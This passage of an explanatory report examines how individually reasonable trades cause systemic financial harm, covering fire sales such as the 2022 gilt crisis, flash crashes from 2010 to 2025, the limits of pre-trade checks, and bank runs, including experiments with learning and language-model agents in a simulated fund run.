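With the smallest impact, each round of sales is less than half the size of the one before, and the sales soon die out. With the largest, the second round is bigger than the first and the third bigger still, and the funds lose nearly everything. The first round is identical in all three cases, so a risk officer could not tell from the fund's own books which case applied.

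### Sales that start only at a limit

The selling rule has also drawn criticism. Taken literally, it makes a fund return to a leverage of 10 after even the smallest change in price. If only one of the 100 funds sold 9, the price would fall by 0.01 percent, and each of the others would sell 0.09 in response, together selling almost as much as the first fund did. Real funds ignore such small changes. *Systemic-risk-efficient asset allocation* (2018) uses this rule for its extreme scenario and acknowledges that the rule may be more drastic than what banks do.

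*Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing* (Cont and Schaanning, 2017) therefore assumes that a bank sells nothing until its leverage exceeds a limit, and then sells enough to get a little below it. Suppose the 100 funds sell only when their leverage exceeds 10.5, and then return to 10. A price fall of 0.5 percent now causes no sales, but a fall of 1 percent causes five rounds of sales and a total fall of about 4.5 percent. If only one fund sells, the others do not follow, because its sale raises their leverage only to 10.009.

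Cont and Schaanning found a similar tipping point when they applied their model to European banks with a leverage limit of 33. In a scenario where banks lose money on Spanish property loans, forced sales matter once losses on those loans exceed 4 or 5 percent, and can make up as much as 80 percent of the total damage. They estimate that a reasonably severe official stress test would assume losses of 4 to 10 percent, so the tipping point is within the range that regulators already consider. In another scenario, with losses on commercial property in Eastern Europe, no bank reached its limit, so none was forced to sell. With the older selling rule and the same data, forced sales destroyed more than 30 percent of the banks' capital almost regardless of the size of the shock.

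Their model also shows how a bank can lose money because of loans it never made. Suppose two banks own the same Italian government bonds, but only one of them has lent in Spain. If losses on the Spanish loans force that bank to sell its Italian bonds, the price falls and the other bank loses money too. Cont and Schaanning measure this link by multiplying the two banks' holdings of each asset, dividing by how much of it the market can absorb, and adding up the results. Many pairs of banks had no holdings in common, but each bank was linked to every other through some third bank. Examining one bank's books would not reveal these indirect exposures, because they depend on what the other banks own and how close those banks are to their limits.

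Better data on price impact reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Cont and Schaanning estimated that selling €10 billion of bonds over four weeks would lower the price of German government bonds by about 0.05 percent and of Portuguese ones by about 0.58 percent, a difference that a uniform figure for all assets would hide. But when they tested a tenfold range of estimates for how much the markets could absorb, forced sales after a large shock cost the banks 10 to 15 percent of their capital at one end and made every bank fail at the other.

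Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that banks have other options, such as selling their most liquid assets first or asking regulators for patience. They consider their model most useful when all banks are constrained by hard limits. They also tested a version in which banks adjust slowly, and the total sales and losses were the same. *Playing with Fire?* (2024) drops the fixed selling rule and models banks that choose their trades strategically under a capital requirement. The chain of sales can continue even when sellers have a choice, because a fund in the example that expects the others to sell does better by selling too.

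### UK government bonds in September 2022

The best measurements of a fire sale come from the market for gilts (UK government bonds). Many British pension schemes invest through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to hold more gilts than the schemes' money alone would buy. The value of these gilts moves roughly in line with the value of the pensions the schemes have promised. On September 23, 2022, the government announced an expansionary "mini-budget". Gilt prices fell so steeply that the 30-year yield, which rises when prices fall, went up by more than a percentage point in four days.

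*Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) uses records of nearly all gilt trades and of the loans and derivatives behind them. The LDI funds held about £300 billion in assets at the start of September, with leverage of 1.9. Their leverage peaked at about 2.8, far below the 100 funds' leverage of 10, but gilt prices fell by much more than 1 percent. Between the mini-budget and the end of October, the funds sold gilts with a face value of £25.3 billion. About £6 billion of net sales came before the Bank of England stepped in on September 28, according to *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground.

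The timing of the sales fits a model with leverage limits better than one in which funds constantly correct their leverage. In the weeks before the mini-budget, the funds' leverage had already risen to almost 2.4, yet they bought another £5.7 billion of gilts with borrowed money. They started selling only after September 23.

Pinter and colleagues separated the effect of the sales from the effect of the news by comparing gilts of similar maturity that traded in the same hour. The mini-budget should have affected such gilts about equally, so they attributed any price gap between those that LDI funds held heavily and the others to the forced sales. On September 27, the gap was 6.87 percent. This estimate is cautious because the funds' sales probably lowered the price of the comparison gilts too. A cruder comparison gives 16.7 percentage points, since the gilts that LDI funds held most had fallen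 by 23.0 percent and those they held least by 6.3 percent. That figure is probably too high, because LDI funds favoured long-dated gilts, which react more to any news.

Using the cautious estimate, the economists calculate that forced sales caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilt prices in the days after the mini-budget. Bank Underground's *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024) also puts the share at half, and notes that the share might have been larger if the Bank had not bought gilts. The gap had closed by the end of October. If the funds had been selling because they knew something bad about those particular gilts, the prices should have stayed low.

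Shleifer and Vishny's explanation for the missing buyers accounts for only part of what happened. Insurers and other asset managers had also been betting on long-dated bonds, so they were unlikely to buy. But hedge funds had made money from the fall in gilts and could afford to buy. Pinter and colleagues suggest they were waiting for prices to reach their lowest point. On the morning of September 28, shortly before the Bank announced its purchases, hedge funds bought £3.76 billion of gilts, 44 percent of what they bought in the two weeks after the mini-budget. Those who sold at the end of that day would have made about 40 percent. Pinter and colleagues call this evidence indicative, since they could not observe the funds' motives.

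The pension schemes were not short of money either. They and their LDI funds held £1,581 billion in financial assets, and higher yields had improved the schemes' finances by making their pension promises cheaper to meet. But only the LDI funds' own assets backed the funds' debts. More money from the schemes would have made the sales unnecessary, but transferring it often required formal approval from trustees, which took longer than the funds could wait.

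The problem was worst in pooled funds, which invest for several schemes, because each scheme could hold back and hope the others would pay. Pooled funds sold about 13 percentage points more of their gilts than funds with a single investor. Pensions Expert's *LDI funds sold 23bn of gilts during market turmoil* reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also named pooled funds as the forced sellers.

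Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that most schemes had tested in advance whether they could survive a one-percentage-point rise in yields. Such a test takes the rise as given, so it leaves out any further rise that the schemes' own funds would cause by selling gilts.

In the gilt crisis, unlike in the 100-fund example, a few people could have calculated much of the total sales in advance. According to *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, three firms accounted for more than 70 percent of the gilts that LDI funds, pension schemes and insurers sold to the main dealers. A manager that runs many funds can add up their planned sales, so three managers could in principle have warned a regulator of most of the sales. Checks on each fund would still have missed the total.

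### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of August 6, 2007, some of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds suffered record losses. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30 percent of its value in a week, and Highbridge Capital Management told investors that one of its funds was down 18 percent for the month by August 8. These funds bought shares that their programs rated cheap and bet against those rated expensive. Since the two sides were meant to balance, a general fall in the market should have cost them little.

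*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposes that at least one large fund with such a portfolio had to close its positions quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more margin. Closing them meant selling the "cheap" shares and buying back the "expensive" ones, which moved prices against every other fund that had made similar choices. The losses then put pressure on those funds to cut their own positions. Similar portfolios were enough to spread the losses, even if the funds had not lent each other money or agreed on anything.

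In a follow-up based on transactions data, Khandani and Lo (2011) dated the selling more precisely. Their simulations point to a brief episode on August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They think funds had been reducing their leverage throughout July, and that from August 8 some of the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew their money. That would fit Brunnermeier and Pedersen's account of how liquidity dries up.

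The evidence is less direct than for gilts, because Khandani and Lo inferred the sales from simulated trading strategies rather than from the funds' own records. They describe the forced liquidation as a hypothesis. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the returns of one such strategy from August 3 to 14 with the price path that a model predicts when all traders try to sell at once. The comparison illustrates the explanation but can't identify who sold first or why.

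### French government bonds in 2026

A more recent case shows that forced selling can stay contained. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) cites market intelligence that hedge funds reducing their leverage had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. It does not estimate their contribution, and it attributes part of the rise to fiscal and political uncertainty. The effects on other markets were limited, and gilts continued to trade normally.

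The conditions for a wider fire sale were still present. The Bank notes that hedge funds with relatively high leverage follow similar strategies in many countries' bond markets, so a loss in one country could force the same funds to sell in others. It warns that under severe market stress, the funds' sales could deepen price falls and pass losses back to the banks that lend to them.

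## What the flash crash records show

The forced gilt sales of 2022 went on for weeks, whereas in a flash crash, market prices fall very fast and largely recover within minutes or hours, often with no news to explain either movement. Programs do much of the trading in these markets, and investigators can follow it second by second in the exchanges' records. For each crash, the records help investigators determine whether the market's rules permitted every order and whether checking orders one at a time would have prevented the crash.

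### May 6, 2010

The best-documented flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000. E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where orders wait in an electronic order book until someone accepts them. The quantity waiting there is called the market's depth.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the official account by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Prices were already swinging widely that day and market depth was shrinking when a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect shares it owned against a further fall. Another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) adds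 the timing of the steepest fall.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's automated sell program starts |
| About 2:42 | The E-mini begins its steepest fall |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini has lost nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 percent of the morning's depth |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture go from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 |
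| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price |

The sell program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In the three days before the crash, an average of about 5,900 E-minis traded each minute. At that rate, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and needed more than two hours to finish. Instead, it sold about 35,000 in its first thirteen minutes, or 2,700 a minute.

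Some of the extra volume came from traders reselling the same contracts to one another. If a fast trader buys a contract from the program and sells it to a second trader, who sells it to a third, the contract adds three to the volume. The program then sells more, although no new long-term buyer has appeared. According to the joint staff report, in the last 14 seconds before a five-second pause in trading, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

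The high-frequency traders and market makers could not have absorbed the sale. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Some accounts kept buying and selling without building up large positions, and the 16 busiest of these were classed as high-frequency traders. Together, the 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term sellers sold almost 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Most of that difference went to traders who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market.

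Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had built up, and the price fell further. But Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in the overall relationship between these traders' holdings and the price. On ordinary days, too, the traders tended to sell just before the price dropped. A checker that compared their trades with their usual pattern would have had little reason to object. The data cover only completed trades, so they don't show how many offers to buy these traders withdrew.

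In the stock market, many firms paused their trading programs or withdrew their offers to buy. For some sell orders, the only remaining bids were stub quotes, which were placeholders that market makers posted at absurd prices to satisfy a formal duty to quote. A share could therefore trade at one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Many of these trades came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level.

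In a statement after the crash, the CFTC noted that CME's system already rejected orders automatically if they were priced outside a reasonable range or exceeded a maximum size. The average E-mini trade that day was for about five contracts, or $250,000. A person reviewing the fund's orders one at a time would probably have seen modest sales at close to the market price and approved them all.

A reviewer who had to approve the whole program at 2:32 might have objected that it had no price limit. The joint staff report notes that the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier program. The crash is an imperfect example of systemic harm because one participant's plan was large enough to attract attention. Even so, the 75,000 contracts were less than 2 percent of the E-minis traded that day.

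### The dispute over what caused it

Regulators singled out the fund early. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that their preliminary findings highlighted one firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m., while some 250 firms traded E-minis in the hour under study. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex distributes market data, calls the fund's program a red herring. Nanex argued that the program never placed orders priced to trade at once, but Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from the fund, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade at the best price available.

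A third paper, *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019), presents what it calls suggestive evidence that the link between markets broke. Normally, traders called arbitrageurs buy whatever is cheaper in one market and sell it in another, so a large seller of E-minis indirectly reaches buyers of shares as well. When this link weakens, the seller meets only the buyers in one market, who may be few (Menkveld, 2017). An unusually wide price gap between markets is a sign that this is happening.

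Five years after the crash, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of helping to cause it by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to give others a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), one of his programs kept large sell orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer and moved them as the market moved. On May 6, these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the order book.

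Some orders on the day of the crash were unlawful. James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that the 2010 investigators had the complete order book but did not look for spoofing. The CFTC's original complaint alleged that the spoof orders had pushed prices down for more than two hours and contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the flash crash. They confirm from their data that sell orders piled up far from the market price in the hour before the crash, but such orders had little or no effect on later prices. Sarao's program also cancelled its orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest fall. They find the official explanation, a large and badly executed sale in an already nervous market, consistent with the data. They can't rule out that some trading programs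 reacted to the false orders, because nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked.

A strict order-by-order check would probably have passed Sarao's orders too, since they were illegal because he planned to cancel them. A check that tracked each trader's behaviour over time could have done better. Spoofing is misconduct by one participant, and the evidence was in Sarao's own record. His layering program changed its orders more than 81,000 times that day and traded only 81 contracts. But stopping the spoofing would not have changed the fund's sale or the shortage of buyers.

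Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 were arriving later and later as the crash began. The recovery started just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began labelling the trades as late. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices they saw, or the flood of trades may have caused the delay. The researchers call this finding preliminary. If the first explanation is right, part of the cause was a fault in shared software, as in the GitHub outage.

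### US government bonds, October 15, 2014

The next case began with a price rise and had no large seller at its centre. On October 15, 2014, the yield on the 10-year US Treasury note fell from 2.02 percent at 9:33 a.m. to 1.86 percent six minutes later, so the note's price rose by roughly 1.4 percent. That is a small move for a share but an extraordinary one for the world's most liquid government bond market. By 9:45, the yield was back at 1.99 percent.

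Staff of five American agencies investigated the episode, and the Treasury Department published their findings in 2015 as *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*. The only notable news that morning was a slightly weak retail sales report at 8:30. Based on past reactions, it should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points. The yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes, perhaps because many investors were closing bets on higher interest rates. The sharpest movement came an hour later, however, and traders' overall positions changed only modestly during its twelve minutes.

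The investigators found no single cause. Several large trades took place earlier in the morning, none of unusual size, and the analysis did not tie the later swing to any large order. But offers had become scarce. Between 9:30 and 9:45, depth in the 10-year note was about 20 percent of its average for that time of day, while trading volume during the swing was 6 to 10 times its usual level. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a while some posted few or no offers to sell. High-speed trading firms kept the gap narrow but offered smaller quantities.

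Each of these responses protects the firm that makes it. A firm that offers to sell $100 million of notes at a fixed price while prices are jumping may lose money before it can update the offer, so it offers less. When many firms offer less, even an ordinary purchase uses up the remaining offers and moves the price.

The exchange that trades Treasury futures already limited the price and size of orders and how fast a firm could send them, and the markets for the notes themselves had some similar controls. No exchange cancelled or corrected any of the trades the investigators examined. The investigators found many trades in which the same firm was both buyer and seller. Two programs at one firm can trade with each other by accident, but doing this deliberately can be illegal. The investigators could not tell whether these trades contributed to the swing, and they saw such trades on other days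 too. Of the four market events in this section, this one best fits the argument that orders that look harmless individually can do harm together, though the harm was mild because trading never stopped and the price mostly recovered.

### Sterling, October 7, 2016

Just after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, the pound fell from $1.26 to as low as $1.15 before recovering to $1.24, according to The Independent. Few people trade the pound at that hour. In *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, found several causes, including the time of day, stop-loss orders and sales by firms that had to hedge options.

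A hedging sale of this kind protects a bank against a promise it made earlier. Suppose the bank has sold a customer the right to sell it pounds at $1.20. As the pound falls towards that price, the bank becomes more likely to have to buy the customer's pounds at a loss, so it sells some pounds now and must sell more as the price drops. The full report, BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), calls such flows "mechanistic amplifiers". As with the forced sales of the 100 funds, each fall in the price leads to more selling.

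A manager who refused one of these hedges would expose the bank to a larger loss. Refusing a customer's stop-loss order would break an agreement with the customer. A price band could reject sales at extreme prices, but the bank or customer would still hold the pounds they were trying to sell.

As in 2014, much of the damage came from traders who stopped trading. The British regulator's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* reports that investment banks and other dealers left the market, which made the fall worse. Chris Salmon, then the Bank of England's head of markets, said in his 2017 speech *Market Functioning* that both people and programs had withdrawn.

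Nobody has established what set off the selling. The BIS report did not rule out a typing error, which an order check might have caught, but found no hard evidence of one. The Irish Times' *What caused October’s sterling flash crash?* reported that little data supported the suspicion that traders had caused the fall deliberately. The BIS report did not discuss the conduct of individual banks, so it does not show whether every order was proper.

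### Cryptocurrencies, October 10, 2025

In the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025, automatic safety rules triggered much of the selling. Many traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and let a trader with $1,000 take a position worth $10,000. A 10 percent fall would wipe out that trader's $1,000. The exchange automatically closes the position a little before that point so that the trader cannot lose more than they put in.

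On October 10, after President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, bitcoin fell 14 percent, from about $122,000 to about $105,000. A fall that large is enough to force the closure of any position with leverage above about 7 if the trader adds no money. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced closures within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. The true total may be higher because exchanges do not report every closure.

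Each closure followed a rule designed to protect the exchange. The program compared one account's capital with its losses and sold when too little capital was left. The rule did not account for how many other accounts were about to trigger it, or how the sales would affect them. Blocking individual closures would also have been unsafe, because the exchange would have had to cover the losses if the price had kept falling.

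Some exchanges could not find enough buyers for the forced sales and turned to auto-deleveraging, in which the exchange closes other traders' profitable positions to cover losses that the failed accounts cannot pay. This hurt some cautious traders who had paired a bet on a rising price with a bet on a falling one. When an exchange closed the profitable bet, the trader was left with the losing one.

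One part of the episode was closer to a design fault. The exchange Binance accepted the token USDe as security for traders' positions and valued it at the price on its own market. USDe normally trades at about a dollar. It fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere, so some accounts no longer had enough security because of a price specific to Binance. The exchange later paid about $283 million to compensate users for losses from this and similar price gaps. It said the worst gaps came after the wider market had reached its low. If so, they cannot explain how the crash began. No regulator has published an order-by-order account like those for 2010 and 2014, so the causes are less certain.

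### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, because of a software installation error. According to a 2013 SEC order against the company, Knight had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new software switched on an old function that kept sending orders without registering that the customer's request had already been filled.

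Knight's faulty server turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies, and left the firm with billions of dollars in shares it did not want. The error moved some share prices sharply, but it came from one firm's program, and switching off that program was enough to end it.

Even in Knight's case, checking each order alone would probably have missed most of the problem, because many of the orders were small and reasonably priced. A program that compared Knight's own running total of shares traded with the number customers had asked for would have found the mismatch almost at once. Knight had a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

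### What pre-trade checks cover

Regulators require checks that could have limited Knight's loss. SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers that send orders to exchanges for themselves or for customers. Before sending an order, the broker's systems must reject it if it would put the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010 and adopted it that November, so it was already in force when Knight's software failed. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule, and the company paid a $12 million penalty.

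The European Union's counterpart, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, has applied since January 2018. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must check each order's price, value and volume, and limit how many messages they send to an exchange. When a program has applied the same strategy a set number of times, the firm must disable the program until a member of staff switches it back on. Firms must also have a kill function that lets them cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

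These rules go further than checking one order at a time, because a limit on a customer's total depends on the customer's earlier orders. But each total includes only the orders placed through one firm. Suppose 20 customers of 20 different brokers may each sell up to 500 E-minis. Even if every broker's check works as the rule intends, together they can sell 10,000, which is more than the high-frequency traders and market makers of May 2010 were ever willing to hold between them. Lower limits would be safer but, like the fixed quotas in the pool example, would block harmless orders on quiet days.

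Pre-trade checks also cannot make anyone buy or sell. In 2010, 2014 and 2016, buyers or sellers withdrew just when others needed them, and their withdrawal moved prices as much as the orders that went through. Cancelling an offer makes the firm safer, so a check designed to protect the firm would not prevent it. European rules require some market-making firms to post prices for at least half of the trading day, but the duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility.

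An exchange is in a better position than a broker because it can see its whole order book and measure how much depth is left, but it sees only its own market. On May 6, arbitrageurs spread the selling from E-minis in Chicago to shares on many exchanges, and no single exchange could see the total.

### Fixed rules and AI agents

The best-understood programs in these events followed simple instructions that people had written in advance, such as selling 9 percent of the volume or closing an account when its capital ran low. A language-model agent could respond to things its owner never listed. An agent told to sell 75,000 contracts might notice that buyers were disappearing and stop to ask its owner. That could have made a real difference in 2010, when one seller's plan was so large, but it would have helped less in 2014, when there was no such seller.

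The people in these markets already had this kind of judgement, and it did not always help. In October 2014, some traders switched off their automatic pricing and traded by hand to reduce their own risk. The people who withdrew from the sterling market two years later may well have made a sensible decision for their employers. An AI agent that protects its owner well might make the same choice, and if many did so at once, the market would lose its buyers just as quickly.

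Buyers can absorb only so much, whether the sellers are people, fixed programs or language models. If traders are willing to hold 6,000 contracts and others want to sell 34,000, someone else has to buy the rest or the price has to fall. The records are good evidence for this part of the argument.

The flash crash records are much weaker evidence about how often AI agents would cause such a crash. Investigators study the days when something went wrong, and the fund's earlier sale of 75,000 contracts, which took more than five hours, shows that a large sale doesn't always cause a crash. Trading firms also write their own programs and keep them secret, whereas thousands of AI agents may run on the same model. That could make the agents' decisions more alike than those of the traders in 2010, but researchers can't measure this effect from the 2010 records. As Aldrich and colleagues point out,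 nobody can repeat May 6 or inspect the programs that traded that day. But researchers can run the same AI agents in a simulated market hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time.

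## Runs on banks and funds

In a run, people rush to withdraw from a shared pool of money because those who come late may get less. Unlike a fire sale, which usually starts with a loss, a run can ruin a pool whose assets are sound. Economists have already tested AI agents in simulated runs.

### Why each depositor is right to withdraw

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the standard model. Suppose 100 people each deposit $100 in a bank, which lends out the whole $10,000. The loans double in value if the bank leaves them alone for two years, but if it calls them in after one year, it gets back only what it lent. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which ones, and the bank can't check who really needs it.

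The bank promises $125 to anyone who withdraws after one year and divides what is left after the second year among the others. If only the 25 withdraw, it pays out $3,125 and keeps $6,875 in loans. These grow to $13,750, which gives each of the 75 who waited about $183. Someone who lent out their own $100 would have had $100 after one year or $200 after two, so the bank in effect insures its depositors against needing the money early.

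The danger is that the bank can raise only $10,000 after one year, and 100 withdrawals at $125 would cost $12,500. It pays people in the order they arrive, so if everyone comes, the first 80 get $125 and the last 20 get nothing. A depositor who could afford to wait faces these payoffs:

| | The others who could wait do so | Everyone else withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $183 | $0 |
| Withdraw | $125 | $125 with a chance of 4 in 5, or $100 on average |

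Each patient depositor gets more money by doing what the other patient depositors do. The model therefore has two equilibria, which are outcomes where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In one, all 75 patient depositors wait. In the other, all 100 depositors withdraw and together receive $10,000 instead of $16,875, even though no loan has gone bad. With these figures, a patient depositor who expects more than 60 others to withdraw gets more by withdrawing too.

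Now suppose each depositor has an agent, and a reviewer approves its withdrawals. The money belongs to the depositor, the amount is correct, and the bank has promised to pay it. The reviewer has no reason to refuse, and learning that 70 other depositors are already in the queue is a strong reason to approve quickly. As in the fire sale, knowing the total doesn't help prevent the wider harm when the reviewer's job is to protect one owner. Only someone who can act for the whole pool could use that knowledge to stop the run, for example by suspending withdrawals.

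The bank could also prevent the run by promising only $100 after one year. Anyone who waited would then get $200 no matter how many others withdrew early, so nobody would have a reason to rush. But the depositors would lose their insurance, since those who needed money early would get no more than if they had lent it out themselves.

### When a run starts

A model with two equilibria does not predict which one will occur. Diamond and Dybvig allow that almost anything that makes depositors expect a run could start one, including a bad earnings report, a run on another bank or even sunspots. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, instead identified a definite point at which a run starts. In their model, the bank's prospects vary, and each depositor has a private estimate of them with its own small error.

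A depositor should withdraw if the prospects are bad enough, even if nobody else does, and should wait if they are good enough, even if everyone else withdraws. A depositor whose estimate of the prospects is just above the bad range should also withdraw, because many of the others probably have estimates inside that range and will withdraw. The same reasoning then applies to a depositor with a slightly higher estimate, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning runs downwards from the good range. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold, and depositors withdraw if their estimates are below it.

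The threshold is higher than the level at which a depositor acting alone would be right to withdraw, so some runs still destroy sound banks. But fear now causes such a run only when the bank's prospects are also moderately weak. A small piece of bad news can also have a very large effect, because it may move almost everyone's estimate from just above the threshold to just below it.

Historical evidence gives some support to the emphasis on prospects. *Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied more than 3,000 runs and found that weak finances predicted whether a run would end in failure better than pure panic did. That finding concerns what happens after a run has begun, and many of those runs took place when people had to stand in line to withdraw money.

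### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise new capital. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) cites the Federal Reserve's figure for the next day, when depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told the US Senate later that month that the bank expected another $100 billion to leave on March 10. Together, the two sums equaled more than four fifths of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10, before most of the queued withdrawals could go through.

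Depositors withdrew $16.7 billion from Washington Mutual over about ten days before it failed in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw more than twice as much in a single day, largely from phones and computers. When people had to visit a branch, the number of tellers unintentionally limited the total rate of withdrawals. A bank with 100 tellers who each served ten customers an hour could pay only 1,000 people an hour. Online banking removed that limit, although nobody had decided that a bank should be able to lose a quarter of its deposits in a day.

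Technology was only part of the cause. More than 90 percent of the bank's deposits exceeded the $250,000 federal insurance limit, so most of the money was at risk if the bank failed. Many customers were young technology companies that shared investors and heard the same warnings within hours. For a company with $5 million in the bank and wages due the next week, withdrawing was the right decision.

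### A fund with 30 AI investors

The most detailed experiments with AI agents model a mutual fund instead of a bank. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues first circulated in 2025, simulates a fund with 50 investors who each own one share. Twenty never sell. The other 30 are AI agents that must each choose whether to redeem their share for 1 unit of money now or stay invested until the fund's project ends.

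The fund has to sell 1.25 units of assets to pay out 1 unit, because buyers demand a discount. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

(50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W) × 2 × θ

where θ (theta) is a number from 0 to 1 for the strength of the economic fundamentals. At a θ of 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 agents do. Redeeming always pays 1, so both "all redeem" and "all stay" are equilibria. Below 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do. Above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77), staying is better whatever the others do.

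The economists also tested a version with default risk, in which the fund's project succeeds with probability θ and doubles the money still invested, or fails and pays nothing. The average payoff from staying is the same as before, so investors who care only about averages should behave the same way.

They compared Q-learning agents, which knew nothing about the rules and learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds, with language-model agents. The language-model agents were separate copies of the May 2025 version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each copy read a description of the game and made one decision.

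| θ | Theory | Q-learning, no default risk | Q-learning, default risk | Language models, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
| 0.5 to 0.76 | All or none redeem | All redeem below 0.56, none above | Nearly all redeem | Some redeem |
| 0.76 to about 0.85 | None redeem | None redeem | Nearly all redeem | None redeem |

Without default risk, the Q-learning agents behaved as if each expected the others to decide by tossing a coin. That assumption gives a switching point of 0.558, which matches the simulations. With default risk, the agents ran on a fund that they should have kept their money in.

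### Why the Q-learning agents learned to run

A Q-learning agent keeps a score for each action at each level of fundamentals and usually picks the action with the higher score. After each round, it updates the score of the action it took. In these experiments, the new score was 90 percent of the old score plus 10 percent of the payoff just received.

When θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, the project doubles the investors' money four times out of five, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. An agent that has learned this correctly has a score of 1.6 for staying and 1 for redeeming. Each failure cuts the score for staying by a tenth, so five failures in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94, and the agent switches to redeeming. The chance of such a streak is only about 1 in 3,000, but an agent that plays thousands of rounds at this θ will probably have one.

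After switching to redeeming, which always pays 1, the agent sees few of the good results from staying that would correct its mistake. It still tries random actions, but the economists made these rarer over time, and by the last round the chance of one was below 1 percent. A lucky streak has a less lasting effect, because an agent that overrates staying keeps staying and soon sees failures. Each agent that leaves also makes the fund sell assets at a discount, which lowers the payoff for those who remain and therefore lowers their scores for staying.

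Psychologists and economists call this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. At a θ of 0.8, the agents first learned to stay, then drifted back towards redeeming. Agents that gave less weight to each new result drifted later, and the slowest had barely started when the simulation ended. Reducing the loss from failed projects helped more. When a failed project still paid 0.75, the point at which agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2, and they no longer redeemed where staying was clearly better.

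In a harsher version, all the investors could redeem, and the fund paid them in order of arrival until its money ran out, as in Diamond and Dybvig's bank. This made redeeming risky too, but runs occurred at even stronger fundamentals, up to a θ of about 0.95. An agent in the queue might still be paid, while one that stayed in an emptied fund was certain to get nothing.

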